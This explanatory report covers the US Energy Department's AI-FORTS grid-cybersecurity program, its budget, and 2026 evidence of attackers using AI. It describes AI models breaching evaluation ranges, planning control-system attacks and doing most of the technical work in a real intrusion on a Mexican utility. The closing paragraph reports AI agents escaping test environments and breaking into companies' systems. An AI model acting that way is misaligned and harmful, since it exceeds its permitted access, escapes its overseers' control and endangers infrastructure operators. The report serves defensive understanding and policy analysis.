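# AI-FORTS: the US Department of Energy's program on AI and energy cybersecurity

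## What AI-FORTS is and what it protects

Artificial Intelligence for Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems (AI-FORTS) is a research program on AI and energy cybersecurity. The US Department of Energy runs it through its Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER). On 10 November 2026 the trade outlet GovCIO Media & Research reported on the program's progress, and ExecutiveGov, a news site on federal agencies and their contractors, summarized the report. The news covered continuing work and included no new award or decision. Eight days later CESER's director, Andrew McClure, spoke about AI and the grid at a conference in Washington. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) mentions no AI-FORTS award either. The latest known award dates from August and is reported in Sandia National Laboratories' *Multiple teams receive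 funding to protect energy infrastructure against AI-enabled threats*.

AI-FORTS began in 2024. According to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence For Operationally Resilient Technologies and Systems* page, it aims to defend energy infrastructure against attackers who use AI, to use AI in that defense, and to secure the AI that energy systems rely on. The best-documented project is Communications and Cybersecurity for the Energy Edge (C2E2), in which researchers at Sandia National Laboratories use language models to help detect and locate attacks on the grid. CESER began funding C2E2 in 2024, and the Department of Energy's post *CESER and Sandia National Lab are Using AI* (3 September 2026) places the project within AI-FORTS.

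In November, ExecutiveGov repeated progress figures from the Department's September announcement, which said that data preparation had been cut from about two months to a few hours and that accuracy was 95 percent. It also reported newer plans. Over the coming year, the C2E2 team wants to try using language models for another task, writing assessments of an attack's impact that a utility's security staff can easily use. Sage Briscoe, who heads AI-FORTS, warned that organizations adding new software to critical infrastructure have to check whether it gives attackers another way in. That warning also applies to the program's own products.

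### From power plant to customer

A power plant generates electricity at roughly 25,000 volts. A transformer then raises the voltage, in some cases to as much as 765,000 volts, before the electricity enters the transmission lines, according to the University of Idaho's *Energy Sustainability*. The higher voltage reduces the energy lost as heat in the wire. The power a line delivers is roughly voltage times current, so at ten times the voltage, the line needs only a tenth of the current to deliver the same power. Heat loss grows with the square of the current, so it falls to about a hundredth.

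Transmission lines carry electricity for dozens and sometimes hundreds of miles, according to NREL, a US national laboratory for renewable energy. They end at a substation, where transformers lower the voltage to between 4,000 and 13,000 volts. A distribution feeder, the local network of power lines, then carries the electricity through streets and neighborhoods, and small transformers near customers lower the voltage again.

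The circuit breakers along the way are switches strong enough to interrupt the current. Their normal purpose is protection, so when a tree falls on a line, the breaker opens and cuts the power. Most feeders have only one source of supply at a time, so anyone who opens the breaker at the substation end cuts off everyone downstream.

### The computers that run the grid

Operational technology (OT) consists of computers and networks that monitor or control physical equipment. Industrial control systems are the main kind. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), breaks their work down into control loops. A sensor measures something physical, such as a voltage, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a target and works out a command, which an actuator (a breaker, a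 valve, a motor) carries out. The loop repeats for as long as the process runs, and each cycle takes milliseconds in some loops and minutes in others.

A utility's equipment is spread over a wide area, so the utility monitors and controls it through a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system. A server in the control center polls the field sites at set intervals, every 5 or 60 seconds in one of NIST's examples. Operators follow the readings on screens and can open or close a breaker many miles away.

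The grid depends heavily on these systems. NIST describes a case in which a transmission SCADA system loses its microwave radio link. Without monitoring and control, a large generating unit may have to go offline. A transmission substation then loses power, and the imbalance can cause cascading failures and blackouts over a large area. Utilities install spare equipment to handle such faults, but NIST cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a deliberate attack, since someone who can disable one link may be able to disable its backup too.

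A controller that has to respond within milliseconds at any hour has no idle time overnight to install a security update and restart, as an office computer does, and a faulty update could trip a breaker or hide a dangerous condition from operators. LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), course notes on the NIST guide, rank availability first among the usual priorities in OT, ahead of confidentiality. They add that older systems often cannot be patched at all, and that real-time requirements limit the choice of security controls. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), published jointly by SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing center, recommends that operations staff and the equipment vendor approve even password changes, and that someone test how the changes affect operations.

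A utility may therefore have to keep running equipment with a publicly known weakness, which makes it more important to quickly detect any attack that exploits it.

### New equipment at the edge

For most of the grid's history, the utility owned nearly all the equipment that could disturb a feeder. Solar panels, batteries and electric vehicles have changed this. Panels and batteries produce direct current, which an inverter turns into the grid's alternating current. Many inverters also help hold the local voltage within limits by automatically supplying or absorbing reactive power, a function called volt-var control. Reactive power moves back and forth between the line and the equipment without doing any net work, but it raises or lowers the voltage. Volt-var control is useful to the utility, but an intruder who alters the settings of enough inverters can use it to push a neighborhood's voltage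 in the wrong direction without going near a substation.

Electric vehicle chargers matter because they draw a lot of power. A home charger can draw 7 kilowatts, several times what a house uses on average, so a single command to a few thousand chargers could make the load on the local grid jump or drop within seconds.

Owners, manufacturers and service companies manage much of this equipment over the internet, so an intruder may get in through a cloud server that the utility neither owns nor monitors. Sidney Wright of the C2E2 team said in Sandia Lab News' *Fighting AI with AI to keep the lights on* that more and more management commands go to devices with cloud connections, and that each connection enlarges the attack surface, the set of points where an intruder can try to get in. These devices are at the outer end of the grid, the "edge" in C2E2's name.

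### The 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid

A cyber-physical attack uses computers or networks to disrupt physical equipment. The usual example is the attack of 23 December 2015 on three regional electricity distribution companies in Ukraine, which cut off power to about 225,000 customers. SANS and E-ISAC described it as the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cause power outages. The US government attributed it to Russian state actors in a 2021 update to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

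The intruders probably got in through emails with malicious attachments. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the first of these emails to May 2014, 575 days before the outage. SANS and E-ISAC more cautiously put the first access at more than six months before the outage. Once inside the office networks, the intruders stole employees' passwords, used them to enter the control networks through the companies' own remote-access connections, and studied the equipment there.

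At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December, operators at one company watched intruders move their cursors and open breakers. At around the same time, the intruders sent commands directly to a second company's distribution management system, and about 30 minutes later they took over screens at the third. Idaho National Laboratory counts more than 50 substations where the intruders opened breakers. Three months after the attack, SANS and E-ISAC cited a public figure of 27 but thought it was too low.

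To hinder repairs, the intruders also overwrote the built-in software of the devices that relayed commands to the substations, so operators who regained their screens still could not close the breakers from the control room. SANS and E-ISAC called this "blowing the bridges". The intruders also wiped computers, arranged for backup power supplies to switch off, and tied up one company's call center with thousands of calls.

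The companies restored power within six hours by sending engineers to the substations to operate the equipment by hand. More than two months later, they were still running the substations manually because they could not operate the breakers remotely. This is a rough, labor-intensive version of what CESER calls operating through compromise, which means keeping essential energy services running while an intruder is still in the system. SANS and E-ISAC rated the impact on Ukraine's grid as a whole as low because the outage was short and reached a small share of customers, but they expected the three companies to see it very differently.

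Much of this account comes from the US team's interviews in Ukraine with staff at six organizations. The team could not examine the technical evidence itself, though CISA notes that other reports and documents supported what the staff said.

The intruders used malware to get in and to slow the repair, but they opened the breakers themselves, using the companies' own control software and valid passwords. Defenders can't detect a valid command to open a breaker with a scanner that looks for known malicious files. Scanners also did poorly at the earlier stage. Only 16 of 52 antivirus products recognized the malicious file from the May 2014 emails, and the infection succeeded.

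The attack left other traces. Analysts at Idaho National Laboratory listed 86 signs that it could have produced, 48 of them tied to steps before the outage, and judged that staff had a fairly good chance of noticing 34 of those 48. They made the list years later, knowing what had happened, so it probably overstates what a busy operator would have noticed in 2015. Still, press reports at the time suggested that the companies did not continuously monitor their control networks for abnormal activity, and the intruders had many months in which such monitoring might have caught them.

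### Detecting and locating an attack

Anomaly detection means deciding whether measurements depart from normal operation. The simplest method sounds an alarm when the voltage leaves a permitted band. But a careful attacker can stay inside the band, and whether a value is normal often depends on other conditions. In the United States, 124 volts at a household outlet is within the usual limits. That reading is unremarkable at noon on a sunny day, when rooftop panels feed the line, but would be strange at the far end of a feeder on a winter evening with no sun and every heater running. Georgios Fragkos, who leads the C2E2 team, told Sandia Lab News that early in the project, conventional machine learning kept missing small anomalies because the signs of sophisticated threats stayed within normal ranges. A more sensitive detector raises more false alarms, and operators who receive too many stop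 paying attention.

Localization means identifying where in the network an anomaly arose. An operator who knows only that something is wrong on a feeder with hundreds of devices cannot isolate the right one, and shutting off the whole feeder would cause the outage an attacker wants. Wright calls localization "key to shutting it down". It is also harder than detection. Electrical disturbances spread, so one faulty or compromised inverter also shifts the voltage at its neighbors, and several meters show odd readings at once. Tracing these readings to their origin requires knowing the topology, which is how the electrical and computer equipment is connected. An earlier Sandia system that Fragkos helped to develop could recognize physical damage, cyberattacks and combinations of the two, but could not locate them.

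Here C2E2 uses a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on large amounts of text to process and produce language. An LLM learns by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text, and in the process it picks up a good deal about how the things in the text relate to one another. Fragkos argues that an LLM makes sense for grid data, which are mostly numbers, because people can describe a grid in words: which components it has, where they are, what each one connects to, and what the instruments read. An LLM can process all of this together. It can also hallucinate, or produce false or invented output, which could lead to a false alarm or a missed attack.

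An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands, that a model uses to represent a piece of text or data. Training shapes these lists so that similar items get similar numbers. For example, "breaker open" would be close to "circuit disconnected" and far from "invoice paid", even though the first two phrases share no words. A program can calculate the distance between two embeddings, much like the distance between two points on a map. It can then compare a new record's embedding with those of many records from normal operation. If the new one is far from all of them, that is a reason to suspect an anomaly.

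## How the program is organized and funded

### From an assessment to a program

On 29 April 2024 the Department of Energy published a summary of its first assessment of AI's benefits and risks for energy infrastructure, which it prepared under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 on AI. CESER led the work with support from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and consulted partners in the energy sector. The assessment covers ten broad sets of uses for AI and four categories of risk, according to the Department's *DOE Delivers Initial Risk Assessment on Artificial Intelligence for Critical Energy Infrastructure* (2024).

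One category is unintentional failure, in which an AI system goes wrong without anyone attacking it. For example, a model that forecasts electricity demand may be inaccurate during a heat wave unlike any in its training data. In an adversarial attack against AI, someone deliberately feeds the system misleading inputs or corrupts the data it learns from. In a hostile application of AI, an attacker uses AI against the energy system. An intruder can also compromise the AI software supply chain by tampering with a model or code library before a utility installs it.

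CESER also announced plans for listening sessions with industry and technical experts that summer and an updated assessment by the end of the year. It wanted to support research on AI tools that protect the energy system against cyber and physical threats, and to examine whether publicly available data about the energy sector becomes more dangerous once attackers can analyze it with AI. The Department did not mention AI-FORTS in the announcement, but much of the later program resembles these plans.

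The reported launch in 2024 seems inconsistent with one of the Department's own budget documents. In June 2025, CESER told Congress in the Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2026 Congressional Justification* that it "will develop an overarching program called AI-FORTS". But the Department's *Crosscuts FY 2027 Congressional Justification* says that AI-FORTS would continue at a slightly lower funding level than in fiscal 2025. The program must therefore have had money in fiscal 2025, which began in October 2024.

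Most likely, CESER was already funding separate AI projects in 2024, including C2E2, and later combined them into one program. The word "overarching" fits this explanation. The future tense is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the 2027 request has nearly the same sentence about Project ARMOR, a program to protect the energy supply of important defense facilities, even though CESER had described a smaller version, Cyber ARMOR, as established a year earlier. If so, the work began in 2024, and AI-FORTS took its present shape over the next two years.

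### The three pillars

The Department calls the program's three aims its pillars and names them Secure From AI, Secure With AI and Secure AI.

Secure From AI concerns attackers who use language models and other AI tools to exploit weaknesses in energy infrastructure. Researchers develop defenses against these attacks and ways to evaluate and stress-test the threats, so that defenders can learn what such attackers could do before they attack a working grid.

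The Secure With AI pillar has the longest list of tasks. These include detecting threats and anomalies, which is C2E2's field, and threat hunting, in which analysts search a network for intruders who have not set off any alarm. Another task is improving visibility into operational technology, so that a utility knows which devices are on its control network and what they are doing. Other projects can help staff decide what to do during an incident, automate security assessments, or let a utility keep operating while its systems are compromised.

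Secure AI covers protecting AI systems that operate, control or defend energy systems, since attackers may target the AI too. A detector like C2E2's would need this kind of protection if a utility came to depend on it.

Most of the 2024 risk categories fit clearly into this scheme. Hostile applications of AI fall under Secure From AI, while attacks against AI and tampering with its software supply chain fall under Secure AI. Unintentional failure fits less well, because the Department of Energy describes Secure AI as concerning AI as "a target of attack". But the program's overall aims include making AI in energy systems trustworthy, which would cover ordinary errors such as hallucinations.

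The pillars have changed since the 2026 request, in which CESER promised to secure the energy sector "for AI", "with AI" and "from AI". CESER did not define "for AI", but it seems to have meant a grid secure enough to power AI, since the preceding sentence is about building secure energy infrastructure to meet demand from AI data centers. Secure AI, which covers the security of the AI systems themselves, has replaced "for AI". Connecting data centers to the grid securely is still a CESER priority for 2027, but the office lists it separately from AI-FORTS.

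The research changed less than the slogan did. The 2026 request already included a dedicated testbed for assessing the security of AI used in energy systems, so this kind of work was planned before Secure AI became its own pillar. The same request also gave a different list of aims, including "active defense measures to disrupt, deter, and recover from cyber attacks". The 2027 request still lists those measures among its priorities, but the Department's description of the three pillars does not mention them.

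The Department presented the 2024 assessment as part of the Biden administration's approach to safe and responsible AI. It now presents AI-FORTS as a contribution to President Trump's AI Action Plan and to the Genesis Mission, the Department's effort to speed up scientific research with AI. AI-FORTS serves the first goal of CESER's strategic plan for fiscal 2026 to 2030, which is to develop world-class security technologies. MeriTalk reports that the plan also covers strengthening infrastructure and improving coordination among federal agencies during disruptions.

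### Who does the work

CESER is a small office that pays others to do most of its research. Its 2026 budget supports the equivalent of 67 full-time federal employees, down from 73 in 2025. Nine of the 67 are at the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The federal staff manage all of CESER's work, from hurricane response to equipment testing.

National laboratories develop the AI-FORTS tools with CESER. Utilities and other operators of industrial control systems try the tools and help expand their use, while universities and research institutes contribute new methods. The Department's program page describes these roles but does not name any laboratory, utility or university.

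The best-known participant is Sandia. On 18 August 2026, Sandia National Laboratories announced that CESER had funded four projects under its leadership:

- GANDALF, which builds on C2E2
- CALYPSO, which is to explain the causes of alarms
- CyPhyAI, which is to select and coordinate responses to attacks
- STAISYS, which is to test AI systems in emulated energy networks

Sandia did not say how much money each project would receive. According to Sandia, the work draws on research from before the AI-FORTS awards, some of it funded through LDRD, the program under which national laboratories choose and fund their own research.

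Sandia announced only its own projects, so the program may include more than these four. No other laboratory is known to have announced AI-FORTS awards. CESER funds much work at other laboratories, however. The Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response FY 2027 Congressional Justification* assigns about $129 million of CESER's $190 million for 2026 to ten laboratories. Lawrence Livermore has the largest share at $22.8 million, followed by Oak Ridge at $22.1 million, Idaho at $20.5 million and Sandia at $16.6 million.

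These sums cover all of CESER's work at each laboratory. More than half of Oak Ridge's money, for example, is for response and restoration, which has little to do with AI-FORTS. Sandia's CESER funding would fall by 29 percent, to $11.8 million, under the administration's 2027 budget request. Livermore is the only one of the ten laboratories that would get more than in 2026.

### The budget figures

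Each year the president sends Congress a budget request, and Congress decides how much to provide (the "enacted" amount). The table gives the figures relevant to AI-FORTS, in millions of dollars. A dash means the Department's budget papers give no separate figure.

| Budget item | 2025 enacted | 2026 requested | 2026 enacted | 2027 requested |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CESER, total | 200.0 | 150.0 | 190.0 | 160.2 |
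| CESER's AI work, from the crosscut table | 33.5 | – | 25.5 | 17.8 |
| Risk management tools and technologies | 113.0 | 74.0 | 109.5 | 84.0 |
| Cybersecurity research line containing AI-FORTS | – | 21.5 | – | – |
| Technology Development line containing AI-FORTS | – | – | – | 27.0 |
| University research and cybersecurity centers | 15.5 | 0 | – | – |

The lines in the table overlap, so they cannot be added up. The "risk management tools and technologies" part of CESER's budget held most of its research, including the cybersecurity and university lines. The administration wants to abolish that part in 2027 and divide CESER's programs into two groups. One would get $39 million to analyze threats and respond to incidents. The other would get $97 million to protect infrastructure and develop technology, including $27 million for the Technology Development line, which contains AI-FORTS. The $84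 million in the table is the Department's conversion of the 2027 request into the old structure.

None of these figures is the budget of AI-FORTS. The $21.5 million in the 2026 request was for both AI-FORTS and research on keeping systems operating while they are compromised. Some of that research, such as designing systems that limit how far an intruder can spread, need not involve AI.

Besides AI-FORTS, the $27 million for 2027 has to pay for research on wildfires, hurricanes, earthquakes and extreme winter weather. It also covers research on physical attacks, such as substation shootings, and on electromagnetic pulses and geomagnetic disturbances, which can damage electrical equipment over a wide area.

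The $27 million requested for 2027 is nearly a fifth less than the $33 million requested for roughly the same range of work in 2026. The 2026 request split that work into two lines, with $21.5 million for the line containing AI-FORTS and $11.5 million for natural hazards, physical threats and electromagnetic disturbances. The 2027 request puts it all in one line.

The Technology Development line does not cover all of CESER's AI work. The office also plans to track attacks that use AI, with money from its $18.5 million threat analysis budget. Its budget for protecting infrastructure would pay for new training on defending against such attacks.

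The Department's crosscut table collects spending on AI and machine learning from every office. It includes the cost of buying and using commercial AI products as well as research, and it gives only one AI total for CESER, with no separate figure for AI-FORTS. That total falls by 47 percent, from $33.5 million in 2025 to $17.8 million in the 2027 request, while the accompanying text describes the reduction for AI-FORTS over the same period as slight.

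Both can be true if AI-FORTS was only part of the $33.5 million. If the table counts all of CESER's AI work, AI-FORTS would get at most $17.8 million in 2027. If that is a slight reduction from 2025, its 2025 funding was at most a little above $17.8 million. This upper limit is inferred from two loosely worded documents, and the true figure could be much lower.

### Is CESER shifting its research toward AI?

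The Department of Energy says its 2027 request continues a shift from traditional cybersecurity research to "focused research on AI dominance" and on how to keep operating when systems are compromised. The 2026 request had already announced the same shift in almost the same words, although MeriTalk described that request's approach as more balanced.

The AI totals don't support that. AI accounted for about 17 percent of CESER's budget in 2025 and 13 percent in 2026, and would account for 11 percent under the 2027 request. Within risk management tools and technologies, the budget line to which the crosscut table assigns all of CESER's AI work, AI's share falls from 30 percent to 23 percent and then to 21 percent. CESER's AI spending is therefore falling faster than its overall budget. Part of the drop could come from changes in which projects the office labels as AI, but the budget papers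 mention no such change.

The 2026 request had a similar problem. The Department proposed to cut risk management tools and technologies by $39 million and said that the money would be "strategically redirected" toward AI and Cyber ARMOR. But the budget line that held AI-FORTS and the research half of Cyber ARMOR was to grow by only $3.5 million, to $34.5 million. Cyber ARMOR would have received $10 million of the total, leaving $24.5 million for all the other work in the line, including AI-FORTS. That was less than the $31 million the whole line had received in 2025.

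The Department's budget papers show less money for AI at CESER, but AI may still make up a growing share of CESER's technology research if other research there is cut faster. If the whole $17.8 million for AI belonged to the Technology Development line, it would be about two-thirds of that line's $27 million. The papers give no 2025 or 2026 figures for the line, so they do not show whether that share has risen.

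By contrast, the Department as a whole is asking to more than double its AI funding, from $889 million in 2026 to almost $2 billion in 2027. Of the 2027 total, $1.2 billion is for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which is to run the Genesis Mission and help pay for new supercomputers. The other offices together would have about $769 million, less than in 2026, and none of the increase is for CESER's work to protect the grid.

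### What Congress has done

For fiscal year 2026, the administration proposed cutting CESER's budget by a quarter from its 2025 level, to $150 million. Congress rejected most of the cut and provided $190 million. The funding act became law on 23 January 2026, almost four months into the fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

In 2025 CESER had $15.5 million for university research and cybersecurity centers, which the administration proposed to end in 2026. Congress gave $109.5 million to risk management tools and technologies, the larger budget line that had included the university funding. That was $35.5 million more than requested and only $3.5 million less than in 2025, so there was room to keep at least part of the university program. The Department's 2027 budget papers do not show how much of the $109.5 million went to universities.

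The 2027 request has no separate budget line for universities, although CESER still describes working with them on research and equipment testing. For AI-FORTS, the Department plans to pay the national laboratories directly. A university could still take part if a laboratory included it in a project.

President Trump's 2027 request, submitted on 3 April 2026, would give CESER $160.2 million, 16 percent less than in 2026. The House Appropriations Committee again disagreed, and on 20 May it approved its own energy and water bill by 34 votes to 25 (House Appropriations Committee, *Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act*, 2026). According to the committee's summary, the bill includes $190 million for CESER, the same as in 2026.

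The committee attached a report to the bill with instructions on cybersecurity. According to APPA, the association of publicly owned utilities, the committee wants the Department to look into AI-enabled tools that help utilities, particularly rural, municipal and cooperative ones, comply with security rules and manage risk. The Department would have to report, within 180 days of the bill becoming law, on its pilot projects for automated compliance tools and tools that check risks from outside vendors. The committee also encourages pilot programs with energy companies that can demonstrate active defense. These instructions overlap with Secure With AI but do not set a budget for AI-FORTS.

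The House Science Committee, which oversees the Department's civilian research but does not decide its annual funding, also took up the request in June. Its background paper for a hearing with Energy Secretary Chris Wright, *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), lists support for AI-FORTS among CESER's priorities and notes that the House bill provides nothing for the proposed Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. If Congress followed the House on both CESER and the proposed office, CESER would keep its budget, but the $1.2 billion behind the growth in the Department's AI total would disappear.

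The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its energy and water bill much later, on 12 November, more than a month after the fiscal year had begun. Its announcement gives no amount for CESER.

A temporary law funds the government at largely 2026 levels until 11 December, which for CESER would mean roughly $190 million a year. As of 24 November, the House had passed only three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Democrats take control of Congress in January. Senator Patty Murray, who is expected to lead the Senate Appropriations Committee, wants another short extension so that the new Congress can settle the budget. In early December, negotiators were discussing an extension into late March, according to The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting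 Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026). CESER would then not know its 2027 budget until halfway through the fiscal year.

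## Attackers who use AI

The threat that the Secure From AI pillar addresses grew quickly in 2026. By early December, Swiss authorities had confirmed that attackers used AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps) to hack critical infrastructure operators, and US agencies had warned of AI-written tools aimed at industrial controllers. There is still no publicly known case of AI helping to cause a power outage.

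To sabotage an energy company's equipment, an attacker has to get into the company, move from its office network to its control network, understand the equipment there and then make it do something harmful. The evidence that AI helps is strongest for the early steps, which are much the same at an energy company as at any other.

### Finding a way in

At large organizations, 88 percent of incidents began in familiar ways, through phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or flaws in public-facing applications and remote services, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, an article on the annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre.

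AI lets attackers search for such openings automatically and keep trying with little effort. The UK NCSC has seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, some of which breached systems or took services offline, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. The attackers use frameworks of AI agents that security testers originally built to probe networks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* cites a count of 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines. In the NCSC's view, the attackers mostly exploit basic mistakes such as default passwords, leaked credentials and misconfigured systems.

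AI can also find flaws that nobody knew about. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of them, in every major operating system and browser, according to POWER's *Project Glasswing*. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system often used in firewalls.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures this kind of ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks a model can complete. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task a leading model could complete 80 percent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that newer models then exceeded the faster trend. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks,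 which would each take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt, so the test could not measure its limit.

None of this work requires knowledge of electricity. But the attacker still needs a way in, and a utility can remove one for both human and AI attackers by taking a system off the internet or replacing a default password.

### From the office network to the control network

Once inside a network, an intruder has to collect passwords and permissions and move from machine to machine. AISI tests how well AI models do this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. Cooling Tower, the range closest to an energy company's situation, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Another range simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network. AISI first used both ranges in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*,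 to compare seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. It found that performance kept rising as the models got more computing power.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed to complete the Cooling Tower range. AISI cautioned that this did not show that the model was bad at attacking operational technology, because it got stuck in the range's ordinary IT sections. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and the corporate range in 6 of 10. Both networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started with initial access.

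AISI published a harder test, the Zero Energy range, on 1 December. Despite its name, the range has no energy equipment and simulates a company doing commercial research. It has separate administrative zones, encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on its computers, and its builders planted no route for an attacker to find. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took administrative control of the research systems in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

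Three months earlier, the testing firm Irregular had found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The results are not directly comparable, because AISI had switched off one of Windows' main password protections and had no security staff watching the network. A configuration mistake also let the models bypass some of the outer defenses. Still, $168 is very little for work of this kind, and many real companies have weaker defenses than Zero Energy.

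The best-documented real attempt to cross into a control network took place in January 2026 at a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area in Mexico. An unknown attacker had broken into several Mexican government organizations, using Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to analyze the collected data. The industrial security company Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusions, most of them malicious scripts written by AI, and described the case in *AI in the Breach*.

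The attacker had shown no earlier interest in control systems. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server that linked that network to the industrial side and identified it as valuable without being told what it was. This took Claude hours, and would usually take a person working by hand considerably longer. Claude then tried to guess the server's password but failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control network by another route.

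### Understanding the equipment

An intruder on a control network faces controllers, protocols and operator screens that most hackers have never used. Language models can supply much of the knowledge these hackers lack. The Mexican attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems, and Dragos concluded that Claude provided that knowledge.

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton tested AI models on real control equipment in an isolated laboratory in Virginia and published preliminary findings on 6 October. The testbed represented a factory, with hundreds of devices, a SCADA platform, a motor and a robotic arm. Booz Allen staff gave two leading models the boundaries of the network and general directions, but no engineering documents, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026). One model identified a protective relay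 as critical to safety and worked out a possible way to take control of it. A protective relay trips a breaker when it senses an electrical fault.

In October the security company Frenos reported 2,520 attempts by ten models to plan a complete attack on water or power systems from information it supplied. Three models produced workable plans about 90 percent of the time. Press reports disagree about what kind of models these were. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes them as leading commercial models, but Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) reports that the three models Frenos considered most advanced overall succeeded only 17.9 to 31.9 percent of the time. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders cannot tell which report is right.

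Some plans skipped critical steps or assumed access that the attacker did not have. A real plan also depends on details that no public manual contains, such as which breaker supplies which neighborhood and how a particular utility has set its relays. Intruders can steal this information or learn it by watching, as those in Ukraine did in 2015. AI can help attackers read documents faster, but they still have to get them.

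### Causing a physical effect

AI models met all eight attack objectives that Booz Allen set, including moving a robotic arm. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports that in one run, a model went from breaching the outer defenses to acting inside the control zone in just over 16 minutes. One SCADA gateway already had trusted connections to 14 devices, so whoever controlled it could command all of them and falsify what operators saw on their screens.

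The models mostly used the equipment's normal commands and default passwords, and a skilled engineer could have done the same. Some defenses worked. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting prevented a remote motor start in one run. A person had to approve every exploit and every action with a physical effect, so the test does not show what the models would have done unsupervised.

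Moving a robotic arm is also much simpler than disrupting a grid. An intruder who controls an operator's screen can open a breaker with little engineering, but causing a wide or lasting outage is harder. The attacker has to know how power will flow after each switching operation and which automatic protections will respond, and has to keep crews from restoring service by hand. Booz Allen's factory had no power network to react to the commands, so its results provide little evidence about this part of an attack.

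### Attacks so far

The cases below show how far attackers got in 2026, with and without known use of AI.

| Attack | Known use of AI | Office systems | Control equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican water utility, January | Claude and GPT models | Breached | Attempt failed |
| Rockwell controllers in US water and energy systems, April | None reported | Not reported | Exploited |
| Siemens controllers in the US, August warning | AI-written scripts | Not reported | Reconnaissance and testing, no confirmed damage |
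| UK gas-turbine plant, between April and October | None reported | Not reported | Plant offline for four days |
| Five Swiss organizations, November | AI agents | Four breached | No access reported |

The Swiss attacks are the clearest recent evidence that AI agents can break into companies that provide essential services. Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced the first cases on 24 November in *Hot topics* (2026) and described the compromised systems as IT systems. Two days later it put the total at five attacks, three of them on operators of critical infrastructure. CNA's *AI agents used in five cyber attacks in Switzerland, government says* cites a report by the Swiss broadcaster SRF that the targets included electricity, water and telecommunications providers.

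Two of the three attacks on infrastructure operators succeeded but did not significantly disrupt services, according to Pplware's *Suíça confirma primeiros ciberataques com IA a infraestruturas críticas*. The authorities have not named the victims, so the attack on the electricity provider may have been the one that failed. The attacks involved weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords and publicly known flaws.

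In August, five US agencies warned that unidentified attackers were using AI to write scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family of programmable logic controllers, which are small industrial computers that run machinery (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The scripts were disguised as legitimate monitoring tools and could read and change a controller's memory. Energy, including both generation and distribution, was among the most targeted sectors (NSA, 2026).

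The agencies judged that the attackers were probably gathering information and preparing for later disruption. George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI also describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing. TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* is therefore misleading when it claims in its headline that the malware is hitting infrastructure "at an unprecedented scale".

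Attackers caused physical harm in 2026, but apparently without AI. Between roughly April and October, they disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing pressure loss and flooding. They also shut down the British gas-turbine plant. Help Net Security notes that nobody has publicly attributed any of these incidents to AI. However, investigators can easily miss AI's role. In the Mexican case, they knew of it because they had recovered a large collection of the attacker's material.

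### How much has the risk to the grid changed?

Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, writes in POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* that AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while infrastructure companies take months to discover an intrusion and recover from it. He points to incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into several companies' systems while pursuing some other goal. An attacker can presumably get agents to do the same deliberately.

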